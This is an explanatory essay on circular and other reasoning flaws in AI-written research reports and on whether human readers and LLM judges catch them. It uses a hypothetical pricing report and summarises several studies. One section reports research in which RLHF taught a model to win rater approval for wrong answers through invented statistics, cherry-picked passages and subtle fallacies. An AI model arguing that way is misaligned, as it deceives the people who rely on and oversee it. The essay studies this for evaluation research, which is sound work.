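# Reasoning errors in fluent AI-written reports, and whether evaluation metrics detect them

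## Circular arguments and other reasoning flaws in machine-written reports

To produce a deep research report, a large language model (LLM), which is a program trained on text, searches for and reads sources, then writes a long report that cites them. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity offer systems that do this, and typical uses include market analyses and policy briefs. The prose usually reads smoothly, but it can still contain reasoning flaws, which are defects in how claims support one another rather than false facts or bad citations. In a circular argument, for example, a claim is supported only by itself, either directly or through other claims. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Deep Research*, a survey of the field, that circular justifications, gaps and abrupt leaps may appear when a model has to combine material from many documents into one line of argument. Developers compare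 these systems largely by automated scores, so it matters whether reasoning flaws lower those scores.

### How a model writes a report

Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, reduce the process to a few operations. The model searches, which returns a ranked list of titles, addresses and short extracts, and fetches the text of individual pages. It alternates between the two until it has a pool of evidence, then writes the report from that pool and the user's question. Most systems also plan and keep notes. Shi and colleagues describe the model breaking the question into smaller ones, which it may pursue in parallel or in sequence, with each depending on the last answer, and storing and pruning interim findings. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes designs converging on the same loop of planning, retrieving, reading,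 updating and synthesising.

*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) formally separates external evidence, which comes from searching and reading, from internal artifacts, such as plans and analyses, which the model itself has produced. The final report draws on both. A forecast that began as a working guess can therefore end up in the notes beside published figures, and a model that loses track of its origin could later use it as a premise. This is only a conjecture about how circular arguments might arise. Yu and colleagues list a related error, in which the model fills gaps in the evidence from its background knowledge and presents the result as a finding.

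### How an LLM judge scores a report

Two experts who answer the same research question will write different reports that may be equally good, so there is no answer key. Expert grading is slow. *DREAM* (Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that experts spent more than 2,800 hours writing one set of grading criteria by hand. Most evaluations therefore use an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares texts.

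In pointwise judging, the judge scores each text separately. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a sample prompt for step-by-step reasoning followed by a whole number from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. In pairwise judging, the judge picks the better of two texts. Judges can favour a text for its position, so Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, ran every comparison in both orders and recorded a tie when the winners differed.

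Either form can come with a rubric, a list of criteria that the judge applies. Pombal and colleagues studied rubrics on which the judge answers yes or no for each criterion. In *ReportLogic*, a benchmark for the logical quality of reports, Zhao, Huan and colleagues (2026) compared pairwise judging with no rubric, with fixed general definitions, and with criteria that a model wrote for the particular question and pair of reports. Judges can also give one verdict on the whole report (holistic judging) or assess it passage by passage (fine-grained judging).

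A widely used scoring method called RACE combines several of these devices. Its designers, Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, found in early trials that a judge scoring reports in isolation tended to give them all high marks. RACE therefore supplies a good report on the same question as a reference. The judge writes criteria and weights for the question under four headings (comprehensiveness, depth, instruction-following and readability) and marks both reports on every criterion. If T is the weighted mark of the report under test and R that of the reference, the final score is

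T / (T + R).

A report that matches its reference gets 0.5, or 50 on the scale of the published results. If such a report loses a tenth of its raw marks to a flaw and the reference's marks stay the same, its score falls only from 50 to about 47. A companion method, FACT, checks citations. A model extracts each statement cited to a web address, the program fetches the page, and the judge decides whether the page supports the statement.

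### Fluency, facts, citations and argument

These methods measure different properties, and a report can have any of them without the others. Fluency is how easily the text reads. Text that is fluent and seems well organised has surface coherence, whether or not its argument holds. Factual accuracy is whether the claims are true, and faithful citation is whether each cited page supports the statement attached to it. Argument quality is whether the claims together give a reader reason to believe the conclusions.

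A claim can be false even when its citation is faithful to the source. Ben Avraham and colleagues give the example of a claim that about 46% of bitcoin transactions involve illegal activity. A 2019 study supports the claim, so the citation is faithful, but the share is below 1% in current data. Conversely, a report can score well on general quality even though readers cannot verify some of its citations, according to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026).

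A report's reasoning can be good even when its citations or factual accuracy are poor, and vice versa. Ben Avraham and colleagues scored three open-source systems with their own tools. Smolagents Open Deep Research led on reasoning, with about 69 points out of 100, but got under 5 for citations, mainly because it rarely attached a source to a claim. LangChain's system had the lowest factual accuracy of the three, 45 against 55 for Tongyi Deep Research, yet it beat Tongyi on reasoning by 57 to 45. An automated evaluator produced all of these scores, so they show only that the measures diverge, and the reasoning score could itself be wrong. Some divergence is to be expected, because a writer can reason flawlessly from a false sales figure or use true, well-cited figures in an argument that doesn't support its conclusion.

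### Validity, soundness and support

Ebert's *Question-Begging Arguments as Ones That Do Not Extend Knowledge* defines an argument as a set of claims in which all but one (the premises) are meant to give rational support to the remaining one (the conclusion). An argument is deductively valid if the premises cannot all be true while the conclusion is false. Validity depends only on this connection, so "All our customers live in France, and Anna is a customer, so Anna lives in France" is valid even if the firm has never sold anything in France. In logic, a valid argument whose premises are also true is called sound. Researchers who contrast a sound report with a flawed one use the word more loosely, to mean a report whose reasoning is in order.

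Few arguments in a research report are deductively valid. Last year's sales figures do not guarantee next month's, but they can still give evidential support. Evidence E supports a hypothesis H when it makes H more probable, or P(H | E) > P(H). Whether it does so depends on a warrant, the reason why the evidence supports the conclusion. The term comes from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, whose model of practical argument Zhao and colleagues built into their criteria. The model has a claim, the grounds for it and the warrant that connects them, sometimes with a qualifier such as "probably" and a rebuttal. If the grounds are that sales rose after last year's price cut, and the claim is that they will rise after this one, the warrant is that customers will respond now as they did then. Writers often leave a warrant unstated, which is harmless when the warrant is obvious.

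### What is wrong with "A, therefore A"

The argument "A, therefore A" is valid because its premise and conclusion are the same claim, so the premise cannot be true while the conclusion is false. If A is true, the argument is also sound. *Circular Arguments Analysis* (2006) applies the standard definitions and finds that if a fallacy is an argument that seems valid but is not, then "A, therefore A" is not a fallacy. Measuring support by probability doesn't expose the flaw either, since P(A | A) = 1, the highest possible value.

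A circular argument does not help an undecided reader judge whether its conclusion is true. An open textbook from the CAUL OER Collective gives an example with two premises, that the sky is blue and that grass is green, and concludes from them that the sky is blue. The argument is valid and its premises are true, but a person who doubts that the sky is blue will not accept the premise that it is, and anyone who does accept it does not need the argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Fallacies* classes this fault, traditionally called begging the question, as epistemic rather than logical, because the conclusion follows but the reader gains no independent reason to believe it. *Question-Begging Under A Non-Foundational Model of Argument* (Suber, 1994) adds that such arguments ought not to persuade anyone, although they often do.

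Mckeon (2015), in *Inference, Circularity, and Begging the Question*, explains why a circular argument cannot support its conclusion. To infer a conclusion is to accept it because one accepts the premises, and nobody can come to believe a claim, or become more confident in it, because they already believe it. Real texts seldom state the same claim as both premise and conclusion, so Mckeon also considers indirect premises, which are the claims a reader would have to accept as support for the stated premises. An argument is circular if its conclusion is among its direct or indirect premises. The Stanford entry gives an example from Descartes, in which we should believe in God because the Bible says so, and believe the Bible because it is the word of God.

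Philosophers disagree about what makes an argument circular. For Ebert, a valid argument begs the question when it could not extend the knowledge of an idealised, minimally competent reasoner. For Sgaravatti, in *Petitio Principii*, circularity depends on the evidence a person holds. An argument is circular for someone who, with that evidence, could justifiably believe the premises only by already justifiably believing the conclusion, so the same text can be circular for one reader and informative for another. Sgaravatti's definition suits research reports better, because their readers often have little evidence beyond what the report supplies.

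### The price-cut report

An online seller wants a report on how many more units of a product line will sell next month if the price drops by 10%. Ben Avraham and colleagues used this question in an experiment that compared well-reasoned reports with deliberately flawed ones, but the passages below are hypothetical. The answer depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in units sold divided by the percentage change in price. Economists call demand elastic when this ratio, ignoring its minus sign, is above 1.

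An early section of the report contains the sentence "Demand for this line is elastic, since the forecast has unit sales rising 20% after the cut." A sentence several pages later reads "Unit sales will rise 20%, because demand is elastic."

Each sentence seems reasonable on its own. A 20% rise in sales after a 10% price cut gives an elasticity of 2, so the forecast does imply elastic demand. The later step is weaker, because elastic demand guarantees only that sales will rise by more than 10%, though an elasticity of 2 would yield exactly 20%. The argument is circular because "an elasticity of 2" and "a 20% rise after a 10% cut" are the same claim, and neither sentence cites any observations of customers.

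A graph makes this visible. Each claim becomes a node, and an arrow from X to Y means that the text offers X as a reason for Y. Walton, a theorist of argument, used diagrams of this general sort in analysing more than 100 cases of circular argument. The price-cut report looks like this:

```
  Sales will rise 20%  ───────►  Demand is elastic
           ▲                             │
           └─────────────────────────────┘
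```

A reader can test a claim by following the arrows backwards from it. In a well-supported report, the arrows lead back to something the reader can accept on other grounds, such as a measurement or a reliable document. A claim is circular when its only support leads back to the claim itself. Both claims in the diagram are circular. A citation checker such as FACT would not detect this, because neither sentence cites a page.

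If a 10% price cut raises sales by 20%, as an elasticity of 2 implies, the seller's revenue rises 8% (0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08). If sales rise only 5%, revenue falls 5.5% (0.9 × 1.05 = 0.945). The report contains no reason to expect one outcome over the other.

A loop of arrows can be legitimate, as in the equivalence proofs described in Fallacy Files' *Begging the Question*. In such a proof, a mathematician shows that one proposition implies the next, and so on back to the first. This establishes that the propositions are either all true or all false, but not which. The price-cut report does about the same for its forecast and its elasticity. According to the same page, a diagram may not reveal a circle until someone has clarified the wording. If the later section had read "because shoppers respond strongly to price", a diagram drawn literally from the text would have shown three claims in a row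 and no loop.

Repairing the argument takes evidence from outside the loop. Suppose the seller runs a two-week test, showing the lower price to a random half of visitors and the old price to the rest, and visitors who see the lower price buy 20% more units per head. The argument then runs in one direction:

```
  Price test: 20% more units at the lower price
           │
           ▼
  Demand is elastic (elasticity of about 2)
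           │
           ▼
  Sales will rise about 20% next month
```

The test can support the forecast because a different result, such as those visitors buying only 5% more, would have required a different forecast. Citing an economics textbook on the meaning of elasticity would have been accurate, but the argument would still have been circular. The new inferences also need support for two assumptions: that next month's shoppers will resemble those in the test, and that the discount creates purchases instead of bringing forward later ones. If the writer also kept the old inference from the forecast to the elasticity, neither claim would depend on that inference any longer, but the forecast would look like a second piece of evidence when it only repeats the test. Sgaravatti's point also applies here, since an analyst who already had the test results could always fairly infer the forecast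 from the elasticity.

### Three other flaws in the same report

An unsupported causal claim asserts that one thing caused another without giving a reason to think so. "Last March's price cut raised sales by 20%" is such a claim if the report's only evidence is that sales rose after the cut. Sales may have risen because a rival ran out of stock that month. In a similar example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, unemployment falls after a gasoline tax ends, and the speaker credits the tax change. In both cases the evidence is real, but the claim lacks a warrant, which is a reason to think the evidence supports it. Zhao and colleagues examined reports that kept losing comparisons and found that conclusions frequently rested on implicit or missing warrants, and that the reports named causes without specifying how they worked.

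A false equivalence treats two things as interchangeable although they differ in a way that matters to the conclusion. Suppose a one-day flash sale at 10% off lifted that day's sales by 20%, and a report predicts the same increase from a 10% cut that lasts all month. The flash sale's deadline hurries buyers in a way that a month-long discount does not. The flaw is close to faulty analogy as described in the Stanford entry, where the similarities between two cases are too remote to support the conclusion. Spotting it requires some knowledge of how shoppers behave, because "10% off" means the same thing in both cases and the difference isn't visible in the grammar.

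Cherry-picking means selecting evidence that favours the conclusion and omitting relevant evidence against it. Suppose the seller has cut the price by 10% five times before, and sales then rose by 20%, 6%, 4%, 3% and 2%. A report that mentions only the 20% rise makes demand look elastic. The average rise is 7%, which would imply an elasticity of 0.7 and a fall in revenue of nearly 4%. Yu and colleagues list a related error, a tendency to rely on early or prominent sources when sources conflict. Every sentence in the cherry-picked report may be true and every citation faithful. Its support graph will also show no problem, because it has no nodes for the evidence the writer left out. A judge could in principle find the circular argument between forecast and elasticity from the text alone, but it would have to look outside the report to find the four missing price cuts.

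## Why readers miss reasoning errors in well-written text

Both halves of the circular argument appear in the price-cut report, but a reader could finish it without noticing that each depends on the other. The reasons are how models learn to write, how people read, and how long the reports are.

### Training on text and on ratings

A language model is first trained to predict each next word in documents written by people. This training never directly checks whether an inference is valid. Analysts often follow "demand is elastic" with "therefore" and a sales forecast, so a model learns to predict that sequence. The analysts usually based their forecasts on sales data, but a model can reproduce their wording without having any data. Learning to predict careful authors' text also teaches a model some real reasoning, but it can still write "therefore" without having done any.

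Developers then train the model on human judgements, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their judgements, and training pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities: R*, whether an answer is correct; R_human, whether a rater with limited time accepts it; and R_train, the score used in training. If raters accept wrong answers that are well argued, the reward model learns to score such answers highly. Training can then raise R_train and R_human while R* stays flat.

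The study tested this on two tasks, using small models of the time. In the first, Meta's Llama 2 7B read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five hired readers, who could consult the story, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program written by another model worked, and they could run it. For each task, the raters judged the model's output on 250 questions, both before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had produced it.

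Approval rose in all three set-ups, while correctness barely increased. The last two columns cover only questions that both versions got wrong.

| Training signal | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general user preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
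| Programming, passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Readers used their full three minutes on the story arguments from both before and after RLHF, so they were not simply rushing the later ones. Before RLHF, the model's arguments sometimes switched from one answer to the other partway through, which readers noticed. Afterwards, its arguments for wrong answers were consistent, and they used invented statistics, passages picked from the story to suit the answer, and causal fallacies that were harder to see. A model trained on correctness itself misled people far less often when it was wrong.

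Later work has cast doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward model was never given the story, so it could reward only arguments that sounded right. The code also truncated the stories given to the language model, and in 86–88% of cases the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. When they supplied the full stories, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and let the model reason step by step, training on general preferences raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. With the new model and prompts but the truncated stories, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Wen's team told them that the limited information was deliberate, because human raters often have little information.

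Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. They also accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in deployed systems trained on users' reactions. The human study still shows that readers with the story in front of them accepted many more wrong answers from one version of a model than from another of similar accuracy. The flawed reward model scored answers without access to the story, much as someone might rate a research report without opening its sources. How often developers train on such ratings is a separate question.

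### How people judge circular arguments

People usually reject a circular argument when the circularity is obvious. Corriveau and Kurkul (2015), citing experiments by Lance Rips and others, report that adults and older children prefer non-circular explanations, even though circular ones are common in everyday conversation. Jarrett (2014), in *Three-year-olds show greater suspicion of circular arguments than adults*, describes an experiment by Hugo Mercier and colleagues with 84 young children and a comparison group of adults. One speaker said that a lost dog had gone one way because they had seen it go. The other pointed the opposite way and said, "The dog went this way because he went in this direction." Both children and adults more often believed the speaker who claimed to have seen the dog.

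A minority of the adults, however, chose the circular argument every time. Mercier's team suspects that some people take such an argument as a sign of authority, as if the speaker had said "because I say so". In a follow-up, the same children chose between a circular argument and a bare assertion, and many of the four- and five-year-olds consistently trusted the circular argument. The follow-up did not test adults, but if some adults respond the same way, they would find a claim more convincing with a circular argument than with no argument.

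Finding a circular argument in a passage is closer to what a report's reader has to do. For a dissertation on how people judge arguments, von der Muehlen gave 20 first-year psychology students and 20 scientists (postdocs and advanced doctoral students) two texts about smoking, each under 400 words. Each text had 22 items to judge, five of which contained a flaw. In the circular item, the only reason given for some people's stronger reaction to nicotine was that they are "more susceptible" to it. Students caught 58% of the flawed items and scientists 76%. These figures combine five kinds of flaw, so they do not give a detection rate for circular arguments alone.

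The scientists took about 34 seconds per item, compared with 24 for the students. When participants thought aloud, scientists considered whether the reason fitted the claim in 47% of their judgements. Students did so in only 12% and more often relied on intuition. Participants were right in 90% of the judgements where they compared reason and claim, and in 75% of the rest. In a separate task, students correctly identified an argument's warrant only about a quarter of the time, and failing to identify a warrant makes it harder to question.

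In *Measuring university students' ability to recognize argument structures and fallacies*, Berkle, Schmitt and colleagues (2023) suggest that circular arguments in particular escape notice because they are valid and so seem convincing at first. One of their examples starts from the premise that controllers, who oversee a company's finances, increasingly advise management, and concludes that controllers are increasingly taking on a consulting function. The conclusion restates the premise, but the new wording makes it look like a further step.

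In one study, 323 students were asked whether short arguments were convincing and why. The ability to recognise circular and irrelevant arguments was statistically distinct from the ability to recognise formal errors and hasty generalisations. This fits the idea that valid but uninformative arguments need a different kind of check, but it does not show that they are harder to catch.

### Ease of reading and belief

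Psychologists use the term "processing fluency" for how easily a person takes in information. *Processing of veracity cues* describes an experiment in which Reber and Schwarz showed people true and false statements, some in black on white and others in hard-to-read yellow on white. People judged the legible statements true more often than chance, whether or not they were true, and the hard-to-read ones true at chance level. Wording can have a similar effect. *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency*, a review of the field, includes a study in which people judged rhyming sayings more accurate than versions that did not rhyme.

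Repetition also makes a statement easier to process and more believable. This could matter for circular arguments, which have to repeat a claim somewhere. A reader who sees the 20% forecast again may find it familiar and assume it has been established, even though the report has added no evidence since first stating it. But repetition is also the best clue that an argument is circular, so it could make the error either harder or easier to notice. The effect probably depends on whether the reader remembers where the claim appeared before.

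The evidence that smooth text makes readers less careful is mixed. *Using a signal detection approach to understand the impacts of processing fluency* cites an experiment that asked people how many animals Moses took on the ark. People who read the question in a hard-to-read font were more likely to notice that it should have said Noah. The paper also cites a study in which a health infographic, which was easier to take in than a plain news story, helped people identify false health news, perhaps because it left them more attention for the content. Good organisation could help a careful reader of a report in the same way. Experiments with font colours, rhymes and single questions also test something very different from the polish of a 20-page market analysis, so fluency is a plausible but undemonstrated cause of missed reasoning flaws in such reports.

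### People checking AI-written text

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested people on chains of AI reasoning into which the researchers had put errors. Trust depended mainly on whether people agreed with the model's answer, so a seller who already favours a price cut may be slow to question a report that recommends one. People who noticed an error reported much lower trust, but those who missed it trusted the flawed reasoning about as much as the sound version. Omissions were the hardest errors to detect, which suggests that readers may also miss cherry-picked evidence.

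*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) compared several kinds of explanation when people could not check the answer themselves. People were more willing to accept an answer, right or wrong, when they saw either the model's written-out reasoning or an explanation produced after the answer. Many readers of research reports are in the same position by choice, because they commission reports to avoid doing the research themselves.

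Expertise helps less than one might expect. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD students to check claims in deep research reports on questions the students had written themselves, in fields where they had published. Among these claims, the researchers hid 143 with known answers, including 120 they had altered to introduce an error, such as a reversed cause and effect, a misattributed citation or an overgeneralisation. The students knew about the hidden tests, and their full pay depended on passing. They reported high confidence but judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly (87 of 143). Only 23 of the hidden claims were sound, so at least 33 of the students' 56 mistakes were on altered ones.

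The students then reviewed verdicts and reasons from three AI checkers in turn, each stronger than the last, and their accuracy rose to 90.9%. Some of the gain may have come from seeing the same claims again. The students used the AI's advice with some care. They corrected their own mistake after seeing a correct verdict on 22% of the claims, and abandoned a right answer after seeing a wrong verdict on only 3%. Evidently they could recognise many of the errors once they were shown the relevant evidence.

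Small overstatements also get past experts. *NewsBench* (2026), which evaluates AI news reporting, describes a fact-checker's review of more than 200 claims that experts had marked true and an AI judge had flagged as false. In 60% of these, the judge was right or the claim was meaningfully ambiguous. One claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, but some remained. The review covered only disagreements between the experts and the judge, so the 60% is not an error rate for experts in general.

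### The distance between two halves of a circle

These studies mostly tested claims or short chains of reasoning, whereas the circle in the price-cut report connects two sentences several pages apart. If the report had put them side by side ("Demand is elastic because sales will rise 20%, and sales will rise 20% because demand is elastic"), most readers would probably object. To see the circle in the original, a reader has to keep track of four things:

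1. the early conclusion, that demand is elastic;
2. the reason given for it, a forecast of a 20% rise in sales;
3. the later conclusion, that sales will rise 20%;
4. the reason given for that, elastic demand.

The reader must then match the first item with the fourth and the second with the third, although the wording differs. Finally, the reader must check that no other passage gives independent evidence for either claim, because a single price test anywhere in the report could keep the argument from being circular. To judge either sentence alone, the reader only has to consider two statements and the link between them.

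The second item is probably the easiest to forget. A reader who remembers that an earlier section established elastic demand, but has forgotten how, will find the later sentence well supported. Von der Muehlen cites research suggesting that untrained readers often merge an argument's premises and conclusions into a single picture. Readers can quickly forget even the conclusion. Berkle and colleagues mention a study in which university students rated their agreement with an argument, and about a quarter could not correctly recall its claim immediately afterward.

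A longer report also has more places where circular reasoning could occur. A report with 200 claims has 199 pairs of neighbouring claims but 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 pairs in all, and a circle can run through three or more claims. A reader can avoid checking every pair by starting from the main conclusion and tracing its support backwards, but still has to find each reason again wherever the report gave it. In a pilot for *DeepFact*, Huang and colleagues saw attention fade over long sessions, and some single claims took hours to check. Their finished benchmark took more than 400 expert-hours for 944 claims, or at least 25 minutes per claim across all rounds, and that work did not include checking how the claims supported one another.

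*Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined scientific papers written by nine AI research agents and found that most unsupported numbers were real values attached to the wrong experiment, metric or run. A program that checked only whether a number appeared somewhere in the agent's files accepted almost all of them. To catch the error, a checker had to trace each number to the result it was supposed to describe. Readers also miss circular reasoning when they check the parts of an argument one at a time.

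The explanation based on distance relies more on what is known about memory and on this kind of counting than on direct evidence. Von der Muehlen kept every flaw within a single sentence and told participants that the texts contained no inconsistencies between passages. Mercier's speakers said one line each, and the experts in *DeepFact* judged one sentence at a time, with the report as context. None of these experiments varied the distance between the two halves of a circular argument. A direct test would place the same two sentences together in some copies of a report and ten pages apart in others, then compare how many readers noticed the circularity. It should also record whether they read the whole report, because a reader who skipped the early section would miss the circularity regardless of their memory.

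## The view that automated judges reward form over argument

Human readers often miss reasoning flaws in well-written text, and LLM judges may too. On one view, a judge's score mostly reflects surface coherence, length, layout and confident wording, so a report can score well whether or not its argument holds. If so, the score should stay about the same when someone breaks the argument but leaves the prose alone, and should move when someone changes only the prose. The strongest form of this view is that judges cannot tell a broken argument from a sound one at all.

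The best support for the first prediction comes from an experiment on automatic reviewers, programs that use a language model to write peer reviews of scientific papers. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, damaged the reasoning of published papers and checked whether the reviews changed. Scientific papers resemble deep research reports in that they are long, cite sources and draw conclusions from evidence, and an automatic reviewer is a kind of LLM judge.

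### Breaking one link in a paper

Dycke and Gurevych describe a paper as having four layers. A method produces results, the results support conclusions, and the conclusions support findings, which are the paper's claimed contributions. In the repaired version of the price-cut report, the method is the two-week test and the result is that visitors bought 20% more units at the lower price. The conclusion is that demand is elastic, and the finding is that sales will rise by about 20% next month.

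A finding is sound if and only if the conclusions beneath it are all sound and together support it. The same rule applies to each conclusion and its results. A result is sound if and only if the method follows good scientific practice and could plausibly have produced that result. Under the model's assumption that every element is necessary, breaking any one link makes the paper unsound. Judging the method takes background knowledge, but a reviewer can check whether the results support the conclusions, and whether the conclusions support the findings, mainly from the paper's text.

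GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, extracted this structure from each paper. It then injected a flaw, meaning an error deliberately written into the text, at one of three levels:

- **Finding.** The model turned a correlation into a cause, reversed cause and effect, or deleted a condition on which the claim depended.
- **Conclusion.** The model added an outcome that the authors had never measured. One paper reported a 5% gain in accuracy on a set of maths problems, and the flawed version also claimed "an even greater improvement of 7%".
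- **Result.** The model weakened or negated a result but left the conclusion drawn from it in place. In one table, it changed a consistency score for ChatGPT from 0.907 to 0.807.

A flawed version and its original form a matched pair, meant to differ only in the injected flaw. Dycke and Gurevych made 391 flawed versions of 133 papers accepted at major conferences on AI and language processing. They also made 540 versions with harmless edits, which changed wording or layout but left the argument intact. Some switched sentences between active and passive voice or words between American and British spelling. Others contained small language mistakes, or had extra white space and tables moved to the end.

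Twelve automatic reviewers then reviewed the papers. They included general models with a short prompt or with a conference's reviewing guidelines, a system of several cooperating models, and two models that their developers had trained further on peer reviews. The researchers compared each review of an altered paper with the same reviewer's review of the original, using three measures:

1. the number of aspects of the paper's research logic that the review discusses, which should rise after an injected flaw;
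2. the share of the review's statements that are positive, which should fall;
3. the overall score, which should also fall.

For each reviewer and measure, they tested whether the average change after an injected flaw differed from the average change after a harmless edit. They used a linear mixed-effects model because versions of one paper tend to get similar reviews. They also corrected for the number of reviewers tested, since with many comparisons some differences will look significant by chance.

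After the correction, none of the twelve reviewers reacted significantly more to the flaws than to the harmless edits on any measure. Two of the 36 comparisons had a p-value below 0.05 before the correction, which is about what chance alone would produce (36 × 0.05 = 1.8).

A result like this could also mean that the measures were too crude to detect any reaction. To check, Dycke and Gurevych built an ideal reviewer by paraphrasing GPT-4o-mini's reviews of the original papers for each altered version. For the flawed versions, they also added a comment about the flaw and lowered the score. The same test found a difference between this reviewer's reactions to flaws and to harmless edits on all three measures, with p-values far below 0.001.

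### Why the harmless edits matter

If an automatic reviewer scores flawed papers an average of 0.2 points lower than the originals, it may not have noticed the flaws, because the score might have dropped after any change to the text. Reviews vary a great deal even when the edits are harmless. When Dycke and Gurevych compared reviews of 48 papers before and after such edits, the most stable real reviewer had 57% of its statements in common between the two reviews, and the least stable had 27%. The change after harmless edits measures this instability, and only a larger change after a flaw is introduced is evidence that the reviewer noticed it.

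The harmless edits had little effect on the average review, even though a quarter of the edit types added language mistakes. Individual reviews changed, but not consistently for better or worse. The experiment therefore supports only the first prediction, that judges do not penalize broken arguments. If anything, it counts against a crude version of the second, that judges simply reward correct and polished prose.

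The reviewers could also have noticed some flaws and still produced a non-significant result. If the versions were independent and equally variable, the standard error of the difference between the two averages would be about √(1/391 + 1/540) ≈ 0.07 standard deviations. A true difference of a quarter of a standard deviation would then probably have been significant even after the correction, but a smaller one could easily have been missed. For example, if a reviewer's scores vary randomly by about a point, and it catches one flaw in ten and deducts a point each time, its average score for flawed papers falls by only 0.1 points, which this test would usually miss.

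The constructed reviewer had a much easier task. It caught every flaw, and because it paraphrased a single review, it repeated 96% of its statements after a harmless edit. Dycke and Gurevych also divided each reviewer's extra reaction to flaws by the normal variation in its reaction to harmless edits. The constructed reviewer scored 1.70 and the real ones between 0.02 and 0.13. The test therefore rules out a strong average reaction by the real reviewers, but they may still detect flaws occasionally.

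The injected flaws were imperfect too. Three postgraduate researchers checked a sample and judged that 90.2% of the edits damaged the paper's soundness and 79.4% changed no more than necessary. If a tenth of the flaws were not really flaws, the average reaction would shrink by about a tenth, which is too little to hide a strong reaction. More seriously, the researchers often disagreed about whether an edit had damaged the paper, with agreement of 0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One source of disagreement was the insertion of the word "significant", which might or might not be a statistical claim. This disagreement makes an unchanged score weaker evidence that an automated judge missed a flaw.

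Some reviewers may never have received the flawed passage, because Dycke and Gurevych removed appendices and shortened papers that were too long for a model to handle well. They ran the experiment in mid-2025 with models that were small or are now old, such as GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Microsoft's Phi-4.

### Newer reviewers and planted errors

Later studies with newer models find that automatic reviewers do catch some injected errors. In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) reused 115 papers from the same collection and counted how often a review listed the injected flaw among the paper's weaknesses. Three reviewing systems built on Qwen3.5-397B, a large model, listed 15–21% of the flaws. A much smaller model that the team had trained to keep a log of claims and open questions listed 27%. It sometimes detected a flaw and recorded it in its log but left it out of the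 final review.

These rates are compatible with the earlier null result, because a reviewer that mentions one flaw in five and deducts little for it would barely change its average score. However, Fang and colleagues did not include a control with harmless edits, so the reviewer might have made some of the same complaints about the original paper.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues tested stronger models on papers more recent than the models' training data. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), they injected 177 errors into 15 astrophysics papers and gave each model a one-sentence prompt to write a referee report. GPT-5.5 detected 60.5% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 11.9%. Much longer instructions raised Claude to 53.3% and Gemini to 37.3%, but hardly changed the result for GPT-5.5. Two small models trained on peer-review data found almost none of the errors. The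 team also ran every reviewer on copies without the injected errors. For most reviewers, fewer than 10% of the issues raised were false alarms, so the detections were not simply the result of objecting to everything.

Many of these errors were wrong numbers, faulty equations or misreported citations, which may be easier for a model to catch than a conclusion that goes beyond its evidence. Zubeldia and colleagues also counted how many errors the models detected, not how much the errors changed the models' scores. Still, a model that finds most of the errors in a paper is responding to more than the paper's style. The strongest form of the view may have been roughly true of the reviewers that Dycke and Gurevych tested, but it is false of the best models from 2026.

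A judge can also overlook broken arguments because it is lenient, whatever the style of the text. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models 1,099 research proposals taken from conference submissions. With a standard prompt, the models approved an average of 74% of the proposals whose original reviewers had given the research low marks for soundness. When the prompt told them to reject by default, they approved only 19.9% of these weak proposals, but they also recognised only 36.2% of the strong ones. The stricter prompt had mostly raised the threshold for approval. To show that judges reward good form, researchers therefore have to vary the form itself, because leniency alone could explain why judges overlook bad reasoning.

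### Logical quality in deep research reports

When Ben Avraham and colleagues injected flaws into deep research reports, the reports' RACE scores fell only slightly. Zhao and colleagues varied both the argument and the presentation of such reports. Their benchmark, ReportLogic, divides logical quality into eight dimensions, based on whether a reader can trace, understand and verify the analysis.

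| Purpose | Dimension | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing | Task alignment and claim clarity | Does the report answer the question and take a clear position? |
| Tracing | Global coherence | Does each section have a role in the overall argument? |
| Tracing | Internal consistency | Do definitions, premises and figures agree throughout? |
| Understanding | Concept introduction and transition | Does the report give the background to new ideas before using them? |
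| Understanding | Local coherence | Does each passage follow from the one before? |
| Verifying | Evidence sufficiency and relevance | Do the main claims have specific, relevant evidence? |
| Verifying | Warrants and causal reasoning | Does the report explain why the evidence supports the conclusion? |
| Verifying | Qualifiers and counterpoints | Does it state uncertainties, conditions and exceptions? |

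Factual accuracy is deliberately excluded from the dimensions. Some of them, such as the introduction of concepts, concern clear writing more than argument, so a report could lose marks on them without a flaw in its reasoning.

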